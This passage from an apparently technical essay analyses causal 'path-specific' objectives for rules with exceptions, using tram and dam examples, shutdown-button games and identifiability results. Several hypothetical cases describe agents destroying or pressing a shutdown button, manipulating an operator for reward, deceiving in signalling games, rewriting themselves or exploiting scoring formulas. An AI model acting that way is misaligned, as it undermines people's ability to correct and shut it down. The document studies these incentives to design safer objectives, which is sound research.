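where $do$ marks an intervention. One action, drawn from $d$, determines $B$. Another action, drawn from $d'$, then produces the outcome with $B$ forced to the value it already has. A distribution $d$ is optimal if no $d'$ scores higher than $d$ itself. In other words, the agent can't do better given the $B$ that its own behaviour produces. Such a fixed point always exists, and finding one is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium of a game.

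For the tram, $B$ is lateness. Departing scores one point more than lingering regardless of lateness, so the only fixed point is to depart every time, which scores 10.6. The designer gets the right result without naming a default.

Taylor's own example is less straightforward. In it, an AI system makes paperclips, and people will press its shutdown button if it makes ten. The score is the number of paperclips unless somebody presses the button, in which case the score rewards shutting down.

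| Action | Score if the button stays up | Score if somebody presses it | What really happens to the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | stays up |
| 2. Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | the system presses it |
| 3. Make ten paperclips | 10 | 0 | people press it |
| 4. Destroy the button, make nine paperclips | 9 | 0 | stays up |

No single action is optimal. If the system always shuts down at once, the button stays unpressed, and making ten paperclips would have been better. If it always makes ten paperclips, people press the button, and shutting down would have been better. Immediate shutdown also looks better if the system presses the button itself, and making ten paperclips looks better if it destroys the button.

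Now let the system make ten paperclips with probability $p$ and otherwise shut down at once. People press the button with probability $p$, so shutting down is worth $10p$ and making ten paperclips is worth $10(1-p)$. These are equal when $p$ is one half, at a value of 5. Pressing the button is worth 2.5 and destroying it 4.5, so the system has no reason to do either, and the 50/50 mixture is the only solution.

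The system never actually scores the calculated value of 5. It either shuts down with the button up or makes paperclips and has somebody press the button, and it scores 0 either way. Destroying the button would actually have earned 9. The designers wanted the system to forgo that, but they presumably didn't want it to choose at random between two useless actions. In the discussion of a follow-up post, *Games for factoring out variables*, Armstrong points out that all these ways of ignoring a variable can make an agent's real expected utility arbitrarily worse than that of an agent that doesn't ignore it.

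Longer problems are harder still. Under Taylor's proposed solution to a ten-step version, the system makes seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shuts down, averaging 5 points. Discussion in the comments showed that the system could average 6 by making eight paperclips and then checking the button, so the proposed solution was not a fixed point.

### The same run or a fresh draw

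The objective in Proposition 1 uses the value that the exception variable would have had in the same run, with the same outside terms. The random draws in the table of defaults are instead fresh values from the variable's default distribution. For the tram's choice between departing and lingering, the two methods give the same averages, 10.6 and 9.6. The averages differ when the agent has information about the exception that will actually occur.

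A comment on Taylor's post gives a minimal example. Somebody tosses a fair coin, and the AI system then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, a button goes down if the coin landed heads and stays up if it landed tails. A paperclip is worth $\alpha$ if the button goes down, a staple is worth $\beta$ if it stays up, and the other combinations are worth nothing. The system can see the coin but can't affect the button, so it should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails.

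Taylor's formula doesn't lead the system to follow the coin. It draws the state of the button separately from the coin the system saw, so a paperclip is worth $\alpha/2$ and a staple $\beta/2$ whichever way the coin landed. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$, the system always makes paperclips and earns 1.5 on average, whereas following the coin would earn 2.5. Another commenter thought this was the right behaviour, because the coin matters only through the button, and the system was supposed to ignore the button. The reply was that designers also want a system to respond to signs that a shutdown is coming, without trying to influence the shutdown.

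An agent with an exception should respond to such signs. Suppose a late tram can speed only on a stretch of track that it has reserved, reserving carries a penalty of 2 points, and the control room reliably warns the tram of every fault before it decides whether to reserve. With same-run values, the tram reserves the track only when it gets a warning, and gains 6 − 2 = 4 points. With fresh draws from the overall fault rate of one in ten, reserving is worth 0.6 − 2 = −1.4 points every day, so the tram ignores the warnings. If the penalty were half a point, it would reserve the track every day, even when it knew there was no fault.

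A designer can reduce this error by drawing the value from its distribution given what the agent already knows. The formulas of Farquhar and colleagues depend on the present state, so they take into account any warning that is part of that state. A warning that arrives later in the run is harder to handle because it comes from one draw and the held value from another, so the agent can't plan to wait for the warning and then act on it.

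Armstrong (2016), in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggests an alternative that avoids the fixed point. A separate, unoptimised distribution over actions determines how probable each value of $B$ is, given the background evidence $e$. The agent then chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_b P(b \mid e)\, \mathbb{E}[U(C) \mid a, b, e].$$

One respondent objected that the separate distribution may have little to do with what the agent really does. If the default is to act at random, and random actions never lead people to press the shutdown button, the agent will be sure that nobody will press it and won't check. Armstrong proposed updating the probabilities after each real action. The respondent liked this but worried that the agent might then rewrite itself to keep its current estimate of $B$ from changing.

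Three years later, a commenter found a more serious flaw. An agent can buy a lottery ticket and arrange for the button to go down whenever the ticket loses, so the button stays up only if the ticket wins. The formula still gives an unpressed button its old probability, so if that was one half, the agent expects at least an even chance of winning the jackpot. A tram could exploit an exception in the same way by lingering whenever few passengers boarded, so that every punctual run had a full load.

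This trick works because the formula conditions on $B$, as if the agent had learned its value. Taylor's formula and the path-specific objective instead intervene on $B$. Forcing the button to stay up in the calculation gives no evidence about the ticket, so its small chance of winning doesn't change.

### Defaults from research on side effects

Researchers working on impact measures have compared defaults, which they call baselines, in more detail. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start (inaction), and the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action (stepwise inaction).

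In one small simulated world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three penalties tested made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is an irreversible change. Both inaction baselines avoided this. In another world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. With inaction since the start as the baseline, most versions of the penalty made it collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, since it would have broken without the agent. The stepwise baseline avoided both failures.

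A path-specific objective doesn't have these particular failures because it doesn't penalize differences from the default. But the experiments still show how much of the agent's past behavior each default keeps. Inaction since the start removes all of the agent's actions, while the stepwise default removes only the latest one.

Forgetting the effects of earlier actions can remove the incentive to prevent harm. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) illustrates this with a car approaching a red light. The car has to accelerate to get anywhere. Once it is moving, doing nothing means running the light and hitting a pedestrian, so the stepwise default no longer counts the death as an effect of anything the car does next. The penalty for accelerating already included the predicted death and applies whether or not the car stops, so the car has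 no incentive to brake. If the baseline is instead inaction since the start, hitting the pedestrian still counts as the car's effect.

For this reason, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reversed their earlier preference in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* and recommended running the default from the beginning. But *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise default, so that the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for one action or penalized at all for not acting.

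The same choice arises with the tram that a glitch held at the stop. The tram may speed under a stepwise default, as with any exception that the agent caused earlier, but not under a default of punctual departure since the start. A default that runs from the start also becomes hard to calculate over a longer period. After a day's service, a city in which the tram never left the depot would differ from the real one in so many ways that predicting whether the tram would have met an emergency there would mean little. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced test environments for side effects, notes that a single inaction state doesn't work in chaotic environments.

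With a stepwise default, the comparison also has to extend far enough into the future. Suppose a tram loosens a part that will fail in an hour. A score that compares only the next minute will show no difference in lateness, and by the time the part fails, the default will start from a state where the part is already loose, so the failure will happen under the default too. Krakovna and colleagues account for such delays by simulating inaction into the future from both the real state and the baseline. The path-specific objective does something similar when it holds every later value of the exception variable at what it would have been under the default action. *Low impact agency (2023)*, a review of this research, notes that the designer still has to make the window long enough to catch delayed effects.

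Researchers also disagree about what a default is for. Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what would happen anyway, even if that is terrible, because the agent didn't cause it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, want it to be a safe policy, which inaction often isn't. If a car on a highway does nothing, it will probably crash. They suggest that experts could design a safe default for each task, but consider the general problem open. For exceptions, the two views differ most when the agent's job is to prevent the emergency.

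### An emergency that the agent prevented

Krakovna and colleagues noticed the difficulty in their 2018 paper. On a winding road, a car that does nothing will always crash, so a penalty based on stepwise inaction wouldn't punish it for spilling coffee, which would have spilled in the crash. A rule against mounting the pavement except to avoid a crash would fail in the same way. If the exception applies whenever the car would have crashed by doing nothing, it always applies on this road, so the rule never constrains the car, however well it is driving.

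In a hypothetical example, a dam's reservoir would overflow onto a town on stormy nights unless a controller ran the pumps. After pumping the water down to a safe level, the controller can either keep pumping or open a gate that drains the rest across a farm. Opening the gate saves electricity worth 6 points, but a rule forbids it unless the town is in danger, and breaking the rule carries a 20-point penalty.

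On an ordinary stormy night, a controller that has already saved the town should leave the gate shut, since opening it would score 6 − 20 = −14. But suppose the default is to do nothing all night. The town would then have flooded, so the exception variable takes the value 1, the permission variable follows it, and opening the gate scores 6. The controller rescues the town and then floods the farm while nobody is in danger. It had no incentive to cause an emergency, and it has not broken the rule as the score applies it, because the objective treats the emergency it prevented as if it had happened.

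A stepwise default helps if the controller decides about the gate after the water has gone down, because doing nothing from then on leaves the town safe. If it has to decide while still pumping, doing nothing from that moment would flood the town a few hours later, so the permission applies again.

A better default is for the controller to do its job competently, running the pumps and keeping the gate shut. On an ordinary stormy night, this keeps the town safe, so the rule forbids opening the gate. In a storm too heavy for the pumps, the town would be in danger even under the default, so the controller may open the gate. This is presumably what the rule's author meant.

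However, competent work is a poor default for deciding whether to pump. Suppose the controller scores 3 points for pumping when the town is in danger and loses 1 point for wasting electricity when it isn't. If the same held value determines whether the town counts as in danger for scoring, the three defaults lead to very different outcomes that night.

| Default | Score for pumping | Score for then opening the gate | What the controller does on an ordinary stormy night |
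|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 6 | pumps, then floods the farm |
| Competent work | −1 | −14 | leaves the pumps off, and the town floods |
| The controller's own behaviour | 0 on average | −9 on average | pumps on three nights in four |

If the default is competent work, the town always counts as safe, so pumping looks like a waste. The last row applies Olah and Taylor's proposal. If the controller pumps with probability $p$, the town is in danger with probability $1-p$, and pumping is worth $3(1-p) - p$. This is zero only at $p = 3/4$, so at the only fixed point the town floods on one stormy night in four.

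The right default is therefore doing nothing for the pumps and competent work for the gate, but a single held value can be based on only one of these defaults.

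## When the exception condition also matters for other reasons

The dam controller needs two defaults because a flood both permits it to open the gate and ruins the town. Holding the danger at one default value removes both effects from the score. The tram example has not had this problem so far because lateness only allowed the tram to speed. On a real line, a waiting tram picks up passengers, a late tram makes people miss their trains, and maintenance prevents some delays. The variants below add these complications one at a time, using illustrative numbers.

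### Benefits that bypass the exception

Suppose the passengers who board while the tram lingers add 3 points. They board whether or not the tram ends up late, so the path-specific objective counts this benefit as part of the decision's direct arrow to the score. Departing on time still scores 10.6 on average, while lingering now scores 10 − 1 + 3 + 0.6 = 12.6, so the tram lingers.

The tram will now be late on every run, but not in order to speed. If the extra passengers added only half a point, lingering would score 10.1 under the path-specific objective and the tram would leave on time, whereas the ordinary score would still favour lingering by 15.5 to 10.6. In Alcaraz's original case, where waiting both brings in extra passengers and permits speeding, the path-specific objective counts only the benefit from the passengers. If the tram decides separately whether to speed, and the default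 is still a punctual departure, speeding adds nothing to its score on a day without a fault, so the tram runs late but keeps to the speed limit.

One of the two games that Sahbane and colleagues built to study deception has this structure. A signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. Its opponent can't see which type it is and wants to attack only if it is weak. The signaller gains 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 point for the move that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Its best policy is to always defend, so that the opponent never learns when the signaller is weak. Sahbane and colleagues then removed the arrow from the signaller's move to the opponent's decision. The signaller could still earn the point for the suitable move, so it learned to retreat when weak, which is the honest policy.

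Their other game has no such direct path. One player knows a number and reports it, perhaps falsely, to a second player, who bets on what it is. The reporter usually gains when the bet is right, but in one round in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. With the arrow from the report to the bet removed, the reporter can no longer gain from lying or from reporting honestly, so every policy scores the same and the agent learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that an agent trained this way will not deceive a human, but also will not persuade, teach or coordinate with one. Both games are small enough to solve by hand, so they illustrate the definition more than they test it.

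### Harm done by the exception condition

In the next variant, lateness also makes passengers miss their connections, which loses 5 points. Speeding wins back some time, but not enough to catch the connecting trains. With the extra passengers still boarding, the score is

$$U = 10 - D + 3D + 6P - 5E.$$

The designer can now choose what to hold at its default value. A full cut holds the exception variable $E$, so all effects of the agent through lateness drop out, including the missed connections. A permission-only cut holds only the permission variable $P$ and lets $E$ take its real value everywhere else. Writing $\bar d$ for departing on time, the score for a decision $d$ is

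$$U(d, E_{\bar d}, P_{\bar d}) \ \text{under the full cut}, \qquad U(d, E_d, P_{\bar d}) \ \text{under the permission-only cut}.$$

| Objective | Depart on time | Linger | What the tram does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.1 | 13 | lingers |
| Full cut | 10.1 | 12.1 | lingers |
| Permission-only cut | 10.1 | 7.6 | departs |

A punctual tram meets a fault on one run in ten. On those runs it gains 6 points for speeding and loses 5 for the missed connections, so its average is 10.1 under all three. If it lingers, it also makes passengers miss their connections on the other nine runs in ten. The full cut leaves out this loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, which is the difference between 12.1 and 7.6. Because the full cut leaves the tram indifferent to lateness, a net benefit of 2 points from extra passengers is enough to make it linger.

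In the causal diagram, the full cut deletes the arrow from the decision to lateness, and the permission-only cut deletes the arrow from lateness to permission. Farquhar and colleagues' definition lets a designer leave out any set of arrows, so both cuts give path-specific objectives. Their Proposition 1 covers only the full cut, and using the permission-only cut for rules with exceptions extends their work. The graphical criterion still applies to the permission-only cut. No counted path runs through the permission, so the tram has no incentive to obtain it. A counted path runs through lateness to the missed connections, so the tram's only incentive to control lateness is to reduce it. This objective is harder to estimate because lateness must take two values in one calculation.

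Removing every effect makes sense for something like users' political beliefs, where designers can't say which effects are good. Effects on exception conditions are often much easier to judge. A tram company can estimate the harm from a missed connection, and a flooded town is clearly bad.

The permission-only cut also resolves the dam controller's conflict. Pumping scores 3 points when the town is in danger and −1 when it isn't, which fits a flood that loses 4 points and pumps that use 1 point of electricity. The designer can score the actual flood and use competent work as the default only for the gate. On an ordinary stormy night, running the pumps loses 1 point and leaving them off loses 4, so the controller runs them. The gate stays shut, as it did before under competent work, and the pumps no longer need a default.

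### Paying to prevent a fault

The last variant has no extra passengers, but the tram can now order maintenance before the run. Maintenance loses 0.3 points and prevents any signal fault. The missed connections still lose 5 points. The default is to depart on time without maintenance.

| Objective | Depart without maintenance | Order maintenance and depart |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.1 | 9.7 |
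| Full cut | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| Permission-only cut | 10.1 | 10.3 |

Under the ordinary objective, a run with a fault scores 11 and a run without one scores 10, because speeding adds more points than missed connections subtract. The tram would therefore refuse maintenance even if no points were deducted for it. The full cut removes this incentive for faults, but it also scores lateness as if no maintenance had been done. Maintenance then affects the score only through its own deduction, so the tram refuses it however small that deduction is. The permission-only cut still counts the connections that maintenance lets passengers catch. These are worth 0.5 points on average, more than the 0.3 deducted for maintenance, so the tram accepts maintenance only under this objective.

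More generally, let faults occur with probability $q$, the permission be worth $v$ points, and the harm from lateness be $h$ points. To prevent the fault, the tram would give up at most $q(h - v)$ points under the ordinary objective, nothing under the full cut, and at most $qh$ points under the permission-only cut. If the missed connections lost 20 points instead of 5, the ordinary tram would give up as many as 1.4 points for maintenance. A tram with the full cut would still give up nothing, so the safeguard would make it worse at preventing delays.

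In that case the safeguard would also be unnecessary. If the score already penalizes the harm by more than the permission is worth, lingering for the sake of the permission loses points under the ordinary objective. The full cut is most useful where the score omits or underestimates the harm, and does the most damage where the score measures the harm about right.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a similar loss in systems that people may need to shut down. They classify causal indifference, which applies Taylor's idea of ignoring an effect to the shutdown instruction, as a path-specific objective. The system prepares both for receiving the instruction and for not receiving it, but ignores its influence on which happens. It has no incentive to stop the person from giving the instruction, but also none to give them the information they need to decide well.

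In their counterexample, a system can earn extra reward by manipulating its operator, who may then fail to request a shutdown even when they want one. The causally indifferent system takes the reward and obeys whatever instruction arrives. The operator's average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the system had shut down. The system manipulates the operator for the reward, not to avoid shutdown, but it has no reason to protect the operator's judgment, just as the tram with the full cut has no reason to protect the signals.

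### Catastrophes as exception conditions

The problem is more serious for threshold deontology because its exception condition is a catastrophe, or the threat of one. The full cut removes the agent's reason to cause catastrophes, but it also removes its reason to prevent them. Suppose an agent loses a point for every death and could use buses to take 600 people out of the path of a flood. If the designer holds the number of people in danger at its default value, rescuing them doesn't change the score, so the price of the fuel is enough reason for the agent to leave the buses parked.

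An agent that counts every death would seldom gain by creating a catastrophe from nothing, but it has a stronger incentive to raise the stakes when they are already close to the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a case from Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) in which the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold. It may then seem permissible to reach the threshold by putting one more person in danger, and then to kill an innocent person to save everybody, including the person just put at risk.

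Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, 999 people are in danger, and the agent never breaks a rule that is in force. If the agent does nothing, 999 people die. If it pulls one more person into danger and then kills the innocent one, only one person dies. Under the ordinary objective, this scores 998 points higher. Both cuts remove the advantage, because the agent would not have had permission to kill if it had left the extra person alone. Holding the number in danger at 999 makes pulling that person in score the same as not doing so, but holding only the permission fixed means that pulling them in adds a death, so the agent has a reason not to.

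The threshold can also discourage rescue. Suppose 1,200 people are in danger, the agent can bring 600 of them to safety, and killing one innocent person would save everyone still in danger. If the agent rescues the 600, the number in danger falls below the threshold, the rule against killing applies again, and the other 600 die. If it rescues no one first, the rule permits it to kill the innocent person, and only that person dies. An agent with the ordinary objective therefore leaves the 600 in danger to keep the number above the threshold.

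Under the permission-only cut, the agent can't lose the permission by rescuing people, so it has no reason to keep them in danger. Whether the score then permits it to kill the innocent person depends on the default. If the default is to do nothing, 1,200 people would have been at risk, so the agent may rescue 600 and then kill the innocent person to save the rest. The rule forbids that killing, since only 600 lives are now at stake. If the default is a competent rescue, the permission never applies. The agent rescues 600 people because 600 deaths score better than 1,200, and it does not kill anyone.

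This last outcome follows the rule, but 600 people die when one death could have saved them. A consequentialist would blame the threshold and be partly right, and no choice of objective would resolve that complaint. According to the encyclopedia, threshold deontologists are unsure how to reason once the threshold has been passed. They might add up the consequences beyond that point, or give extra weight to harm that the agent does itself.

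### Permissions that no longer exist

The permission-only cut has a similar flaw on the tram line. The score of 10.3 for ordering maintenance includes 0.6 for speeding after faults, although the maintenance prevents every fault. If the tram can speed only when it is actually late, it will collect 9.7, which is less than the 10.1 it would have averaged without maintenance.

Whether the tram is wrong to order the maintenance depends on what the 6 points for speeding stand for. If they measure everything that matters about speeding, a run with a fault is better than one without, and the company should not pay to prevent faults. But the points probably leave out the danger to pedestrians, because the company expected the speed limit to deal with it. Designers often write a rule because they can't put a reliable number on what it protects. In that case, the extra points exaggerate how good a faulty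 run is, and the tram is right to order the maintenance.

The credited permission causes trouble when the tram can act on it. Suppose the maintenance crew finds a worn part that would have failed that day. The tram will now be punctual, but it is still scored as if it had permission to speed. If nothing else enforces the speed limit, the tram speeds even though it is on time. If a separate device enforces the limit, the tram may give up 2 points to reserve a stretch of fast track in order to gain 6, and then be unable to use the track.

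Any score that withdraws a valuable permission when the agent prevents the emergency gives the agent some reason to let the emergency happen. If the designer counts the permission only when the tram would have been late under the default and is actually late, the tram still gains nothing by lingering on a day without a fault, and it no longer gets credit for speeding when it is punctual. But maintenance now removes a permission that the tram would otherwise have had. The tram therefore refuses maintenance again, because it scores 9.7 with maintenance and 10.1 without. The designer has to accept either this incentive or credit for permissions that no longer exist.

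Choosing a different default may avoid the worst of this. If the default for the permission includes maintenance, the tram scores 9.5 without maintenance and 9.7 with it, so it still orders the work. It also gets no credit for speeding after faults that the work would have prevented. But a tram that skips maintenance and then has a fault doesn't get the permission, even though its passengers are late. A company may dislike that if it wants late passengers to get home quickly whoever is to blame.

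The problem also matters less when the forbidden act is useful only in the emergency. A parent whose child has recovered has no reason to race to the hospital, so a score that still permits speeding does no harm. The tram's case is harder because speeding earns 6 points whether or not anyone needs it to hurry. Unfortunately, an agent is most likely to bring about an exception when it wants to do the forbidden act for some other reason, which is also when a leftover permission is dangerous.

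The cut also requires a permission variable separate from the exception condition. The tram example has one because a company can write down when speeding is allowed and apply that rule separately from the other effects of lateness. The ice-cream experiment of Farquhar and colleagues has no such variable, because the person physically blocks the short way. A designer could add a variable for whether the route is open and hold it at "blocked", but the score would then describe a world in which the person is in the river and still in the way. A designer can program a simulation to calculate this, but no real situation matches it.

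An agent that has learned from examples when a rule lapses may present the same difficulty, because it may have no part that corresponds to permission alone. Taylor warned in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* that it would be difficult to define the ignored channel precisely in any practical application. That warning applies more strongly to the permission-only cut, because it requires a finer definition than the full cut.

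### Who decides which effects count

Some effects of an exception are hard to classify even when the diagram is clear. Suppose signals give late trams priority at junctions, which is worth 2 points, and there are no extra passengers or missed connections to consider. A punctual tram then averages 10.8. If the designer treats priority as an ordinary effect of lateness, the permission-only cut counts it in full and lingering scores 11.6, so the tram lingers to get priority. If the designer treats priority as another privilege of late trams, and holds it at its default along with the permission to speed, lingering scores 9.8 and the tram departs. The facts are the same under both treatments, and no measurement would show which is correct.

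Farquhar and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. They call the choice of what to protect "a complicated ethical decision" but say little about who should make it. Research on fairness has dealt with the question for longer, since a person's sex or race may affect a decision along several paths, only some of which people accept. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) calls a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only. As *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains, this definition formalises the intuition that some influence of such an attribute may be legitimate. To apply the definition, someone must first list the unfair paths.

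A recent method for text generation makes that choice explicit. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) give the example of an analyst who asks a language model to invent job applicants. The analyst wants to remove the direct effect of sex on employment and salary but keep differences that arise through education, so the analyst names education as an exempt variable, and the method keeps any path that passes through it. In the tram example, a designer could obtain the permission-only cut by adding a variable for missed connections and exempting it. Exempting lateness itself would restore the ordinary objective, because the path to the permission also runs through lateness.

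American employment law constrains the analyst's choice. *PopResume* (2026) describes a framework in which an employer may justify a disparity between groups by showing that it arises from job-related criteria that the business needs. Liability then depends on whether the disparity arose through permissible or impermissible paths. Rules with exceptions sometimes come with similar guidance. If a speed limit lapses "so that passengers can make their connections", the designer can infer which effects of lateness the rule's authors cared about. Many rules give no reason, though, and moral constraints have no legislature whose intent the designer could consult.

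Better data would settle only part of the disagreement. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) point out that one account may treat education, for example, as a legitimate link between sex and income, while another treats it as a sign of accumulated disadvantage. Deciding between them takes moral judgment as well as statistics. The causal diagram may also be in doubt. When they ran three methods for learning causal structure on the same income data, paths that mattered for fairness appeared under some methods and were missing or unresolved under others. They propose a standard document recording the assumptions and omissions behind each fairness claim. Designers could keep a similar record of why they counted one effect of an exception and ignored another.

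A record would help most where the designer gains from the choice of which effects to ignore. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, concludes that moral constraints with thresholds are open to political abuse because officials have so much freedom to decide which acts a constraint covers and when it gives way. Choosing which effects to ignore gives them more of that freedom. A security service that wrote its own objective could hold the permission to torture at its default but still count the larger budget that follows a serious plot as an ordinary effect of the danger. It would then have a reason to let the plot grow, even though its objective gave it no credit for the permission.

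## When the objective can be estimated

After deciding which effects of an exception to count, the designer still has to calculate the score. For the tram this took only arithmetic, because the model specified what would happen under either action. In practice the designer has to learn this from data, and even unlimited, perfectly controlled experiments may not determine the score. This is because a path-specific score combines what happens under two different actions in a single case, and the designer can observe the result of only one action in each case.

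Medical statisticians have the same difficulty. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, consider a patient who receives one treatment while an intermediate variable, such as blood pressure, keeps the value it would have had under another. To observe this, a researcher would have to give the patient the other treatment, record the blood pressure, and then start again as if nothing had happened, which is rarely possible. Similarly, if a tram lingered on Tuesday morning, nobody can observe whether it would have been late that morning if it had left on time. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, conclude that researchers always need some untestable assumption to learn about such mixed outcomes.

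With a modest assumption, a designer can still piece some path-specific scores together from separate experiments. Take the full cut, which holds the exception variable at its default value for every purpose, and a single decision. The expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(d, E_{\bar d})] = \sum_e \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D=d, E=e)]\; P(E=e \mid do(D=\bar d)).$$

One experiment measures how often a tram that departs on time is late, which is one run in ten. Another measures a lingering tram's score when it is punctual (9) and when it is late (15). Weighting these scores by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 9.6, as before. Lingering trams are always late in the ordinary records, so for the second experiment the company would have to get one back on schedule, perhaps by clearing the junctions ahead of it. The formula also assumes that nothing outside the model affects both lateness and the rest of the score, as heavy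 rain would if it delayed trams and kept passengers at home.

### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found the condition under which this piecing together fails. Let $g$ be the set of arrows that count. A variable $R$, other than the decision itself, is a recanting witness if the diagram contains all three of the following:

- a directed path from the decision to $R$ that lies in $g$;
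- a directed path from $R$ to the utility that lies in $g$;
- a directed path from $R$ to the utility that does not lie in $g$, because it uses at least one ignored arrow.

The results of every possible experiment on the variables in the diagram determine the path-specific effect if there is no recanting witness and each outside term affects only one variable. If there is a recanting witness, those results do not, in general, determine the effect. $R$ is called a recanting witness because, in the calculation, it must take the value that goes with the agent's action along one path and the value that goes with the default along another, like a witness who changes their story.

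Farquhar and colleagues cite this result but reverse a negation, writing that an effect is unidentifiable if and only if no such variable exists. A witness's presence makes the effect unidentifiable, and their next example agrees with this original criterion.

The original paper illustrates the criterion with the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for pneumonia and painkillers for headaches. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. This effect can't be estimated because pneumonia is a recanting witness: it must take its value with AZT when it affects survival directly, but its value without AZT when it determines antibiotic use. The corresponding effect for painkillers can be estimated, because in this model headaches affect survival only through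 painkillers.

Avin and colleagues prove that experiments can't settle the matter by constructing two models that predict the same result for every experiment. Cases come in three equally common kinds, which the experimenter can't tell apart.

| Kind of case | Model A, action 0 | Model A, action 1 | Model B, action 0 | Model B, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $R=0$ | $R=1$ | $R=1$ | $R=1$ |
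| 2 | $R=1$ | $R=0$ | $R=1$ | $R=0$ |
| 3 | $R=1$ | $R=0$ | $R=0$ | $R=0$ |

In both models, $R$ equals 1 in two-thirds of cases under action 0 and in one-third under action 1. Changing the action always changes $R$ in Model A, but only in one case in three in Model B. When an outcome that depends on $R$ by two routes is added to each model and one route is ignored, the outcome's path-specific probability is 1 in Model A and 5/6 in Model B.

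### Where the witness appears in each cut

With a full cut and a single decision that affects the exception directly, there is no witness, because the only ignored arrow leaves the decision itself. Over several steps there usually is one. Suppose a tram lets a crowd build up at one stop. The crowd brings in fares, which count, and slows boarding at the next stop, which makes the tram late. The crowd is a witness because the score must be calculated using the real crowd for the fares and the crowd there would have been by default for the lateness. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the robust state one step after the decision is such a witness, and accept that experiments can identify their objective only for effects over a single step. Any earlier state that affects the exception, and also affects the utility by another route, causes the same problem. Over a day's service, that could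 include the tram's position, load and brake condition.

The permission-only cut holds only the permission at its default value, so the exception variable is itself a witness, even for a single decision. Lingering makes the tram late. The objective counts the points lost when lateness causes missed connections, but ignores the effect of lateness through permission to speed.

If lateness mattered only because it gave permission, there would be no witness. Avin and colleagues prove that when every arrow leaving a variable is ignored, ignoring the arrows entering it instead gives the same effect, which is why the two cuts coincided in the simplest version of the tram. They also show that one can rewrite any effect without a witness so that it ignores only arrows leaving the decision. But the permission-only cut ignores an arrow further along, and the designer can't move that cut back to the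 decision without also removing the missed connections from the score.

### An emergency that trials cannot pin down

Suppose the dam controller can open an old canal in the afternoon. On stormy nights, the town is in danger with probability 0.2 if the canal stays shut, which is the default, and 0.6 if it is open. This time, draining the reservoir across the farm is worth 10 points, but only if the town really is in danger and the held permission allows it. Leaving aside other effects, the permission-only score for a decision $d$ about the canal is

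$$10 \times P(E_d = 1 \text{ and } E_{\bar d} = 1).$$

Trials can establish the figures 0.2 and 0.6 to any precision, but they can't show how many nights would be dangerous both with the canal open and with it shut, because the canal is in only one of those states on any given night.

| What opening the canal does (nights in 10) | Danger either way | Danger only if shut | Danger only if open | Safe either way | Score for opening |
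|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never prevents an emergency | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Makes the two outcomes independent | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Prevents every natural emergency | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

In each row, there is danger on two nights in ten with the canal shut and on six in ten with it open. The top row would be right if the canal's only effect were to carry more water towards the town. The bottom row would be right if the canal relieved the river in the storms that would otherwise have flooded the town, but had a weak bank that burst in other storms. The same trials are consistent with any score from 0 to 2.

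Leaving the canal shut scores exactly 2, because the real danger and the default danger are then the same. Opening it never scores higher, so the controller has no reason to open it just to get the permission. But suppose the open canal also generates electricity worth 1 point. Opening it then scores between 1 and 3, and whether the controller should do so depends on a number that cannot be learned from any trial. The full cut avoids this problem here by using the default danger for every purpose, which gives both choices 2 points before the electricity is counted.

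### When the effects simply add

The difficulty in this example comes from requiring a real emergency and a held permission together. Suppose instead that the permission is worth $v$ points whether or not the emergency is real, and the emergency does $h$ points of harm whether or not the agent has permission. Writing $b_d$ for everything else the decision brings, the expected score is

$$b_d + v\,P(E_{\bar d}=1) - h\,P(E_d=1).$$

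Each probability involves only one action, so each can come from its own experiment. This is why the permission-only score of 7.6 for a lingering tram was easy to calculate, even though lateness is a recanting witness in that example. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception to their criterion. The criterion shows that experiments are insufficient in general, not that they are insufficient for every utility function.

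If the permission is worth an extra $k$ points when the emergency is real, the score gains a term $k\,P(E_d=1 \text{ and } E_{\bar d}=1)$, which is its only uncertain part. With the canal's probabilities, this term can vary by $0.2k$. The uncertainty also disappears if the action makes the exception certain or impossible. For example, a lingering tram is always late, so the runs on which it is late either way are the one in ten on which a punctual tram would have been late.

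Additive scores are easiest to estimate where the permission-only cut is least safe. A leftover permission is harmless when the forbidden act is useful only in a real emergency, but that dependence on an emergency creates the uncertain term.

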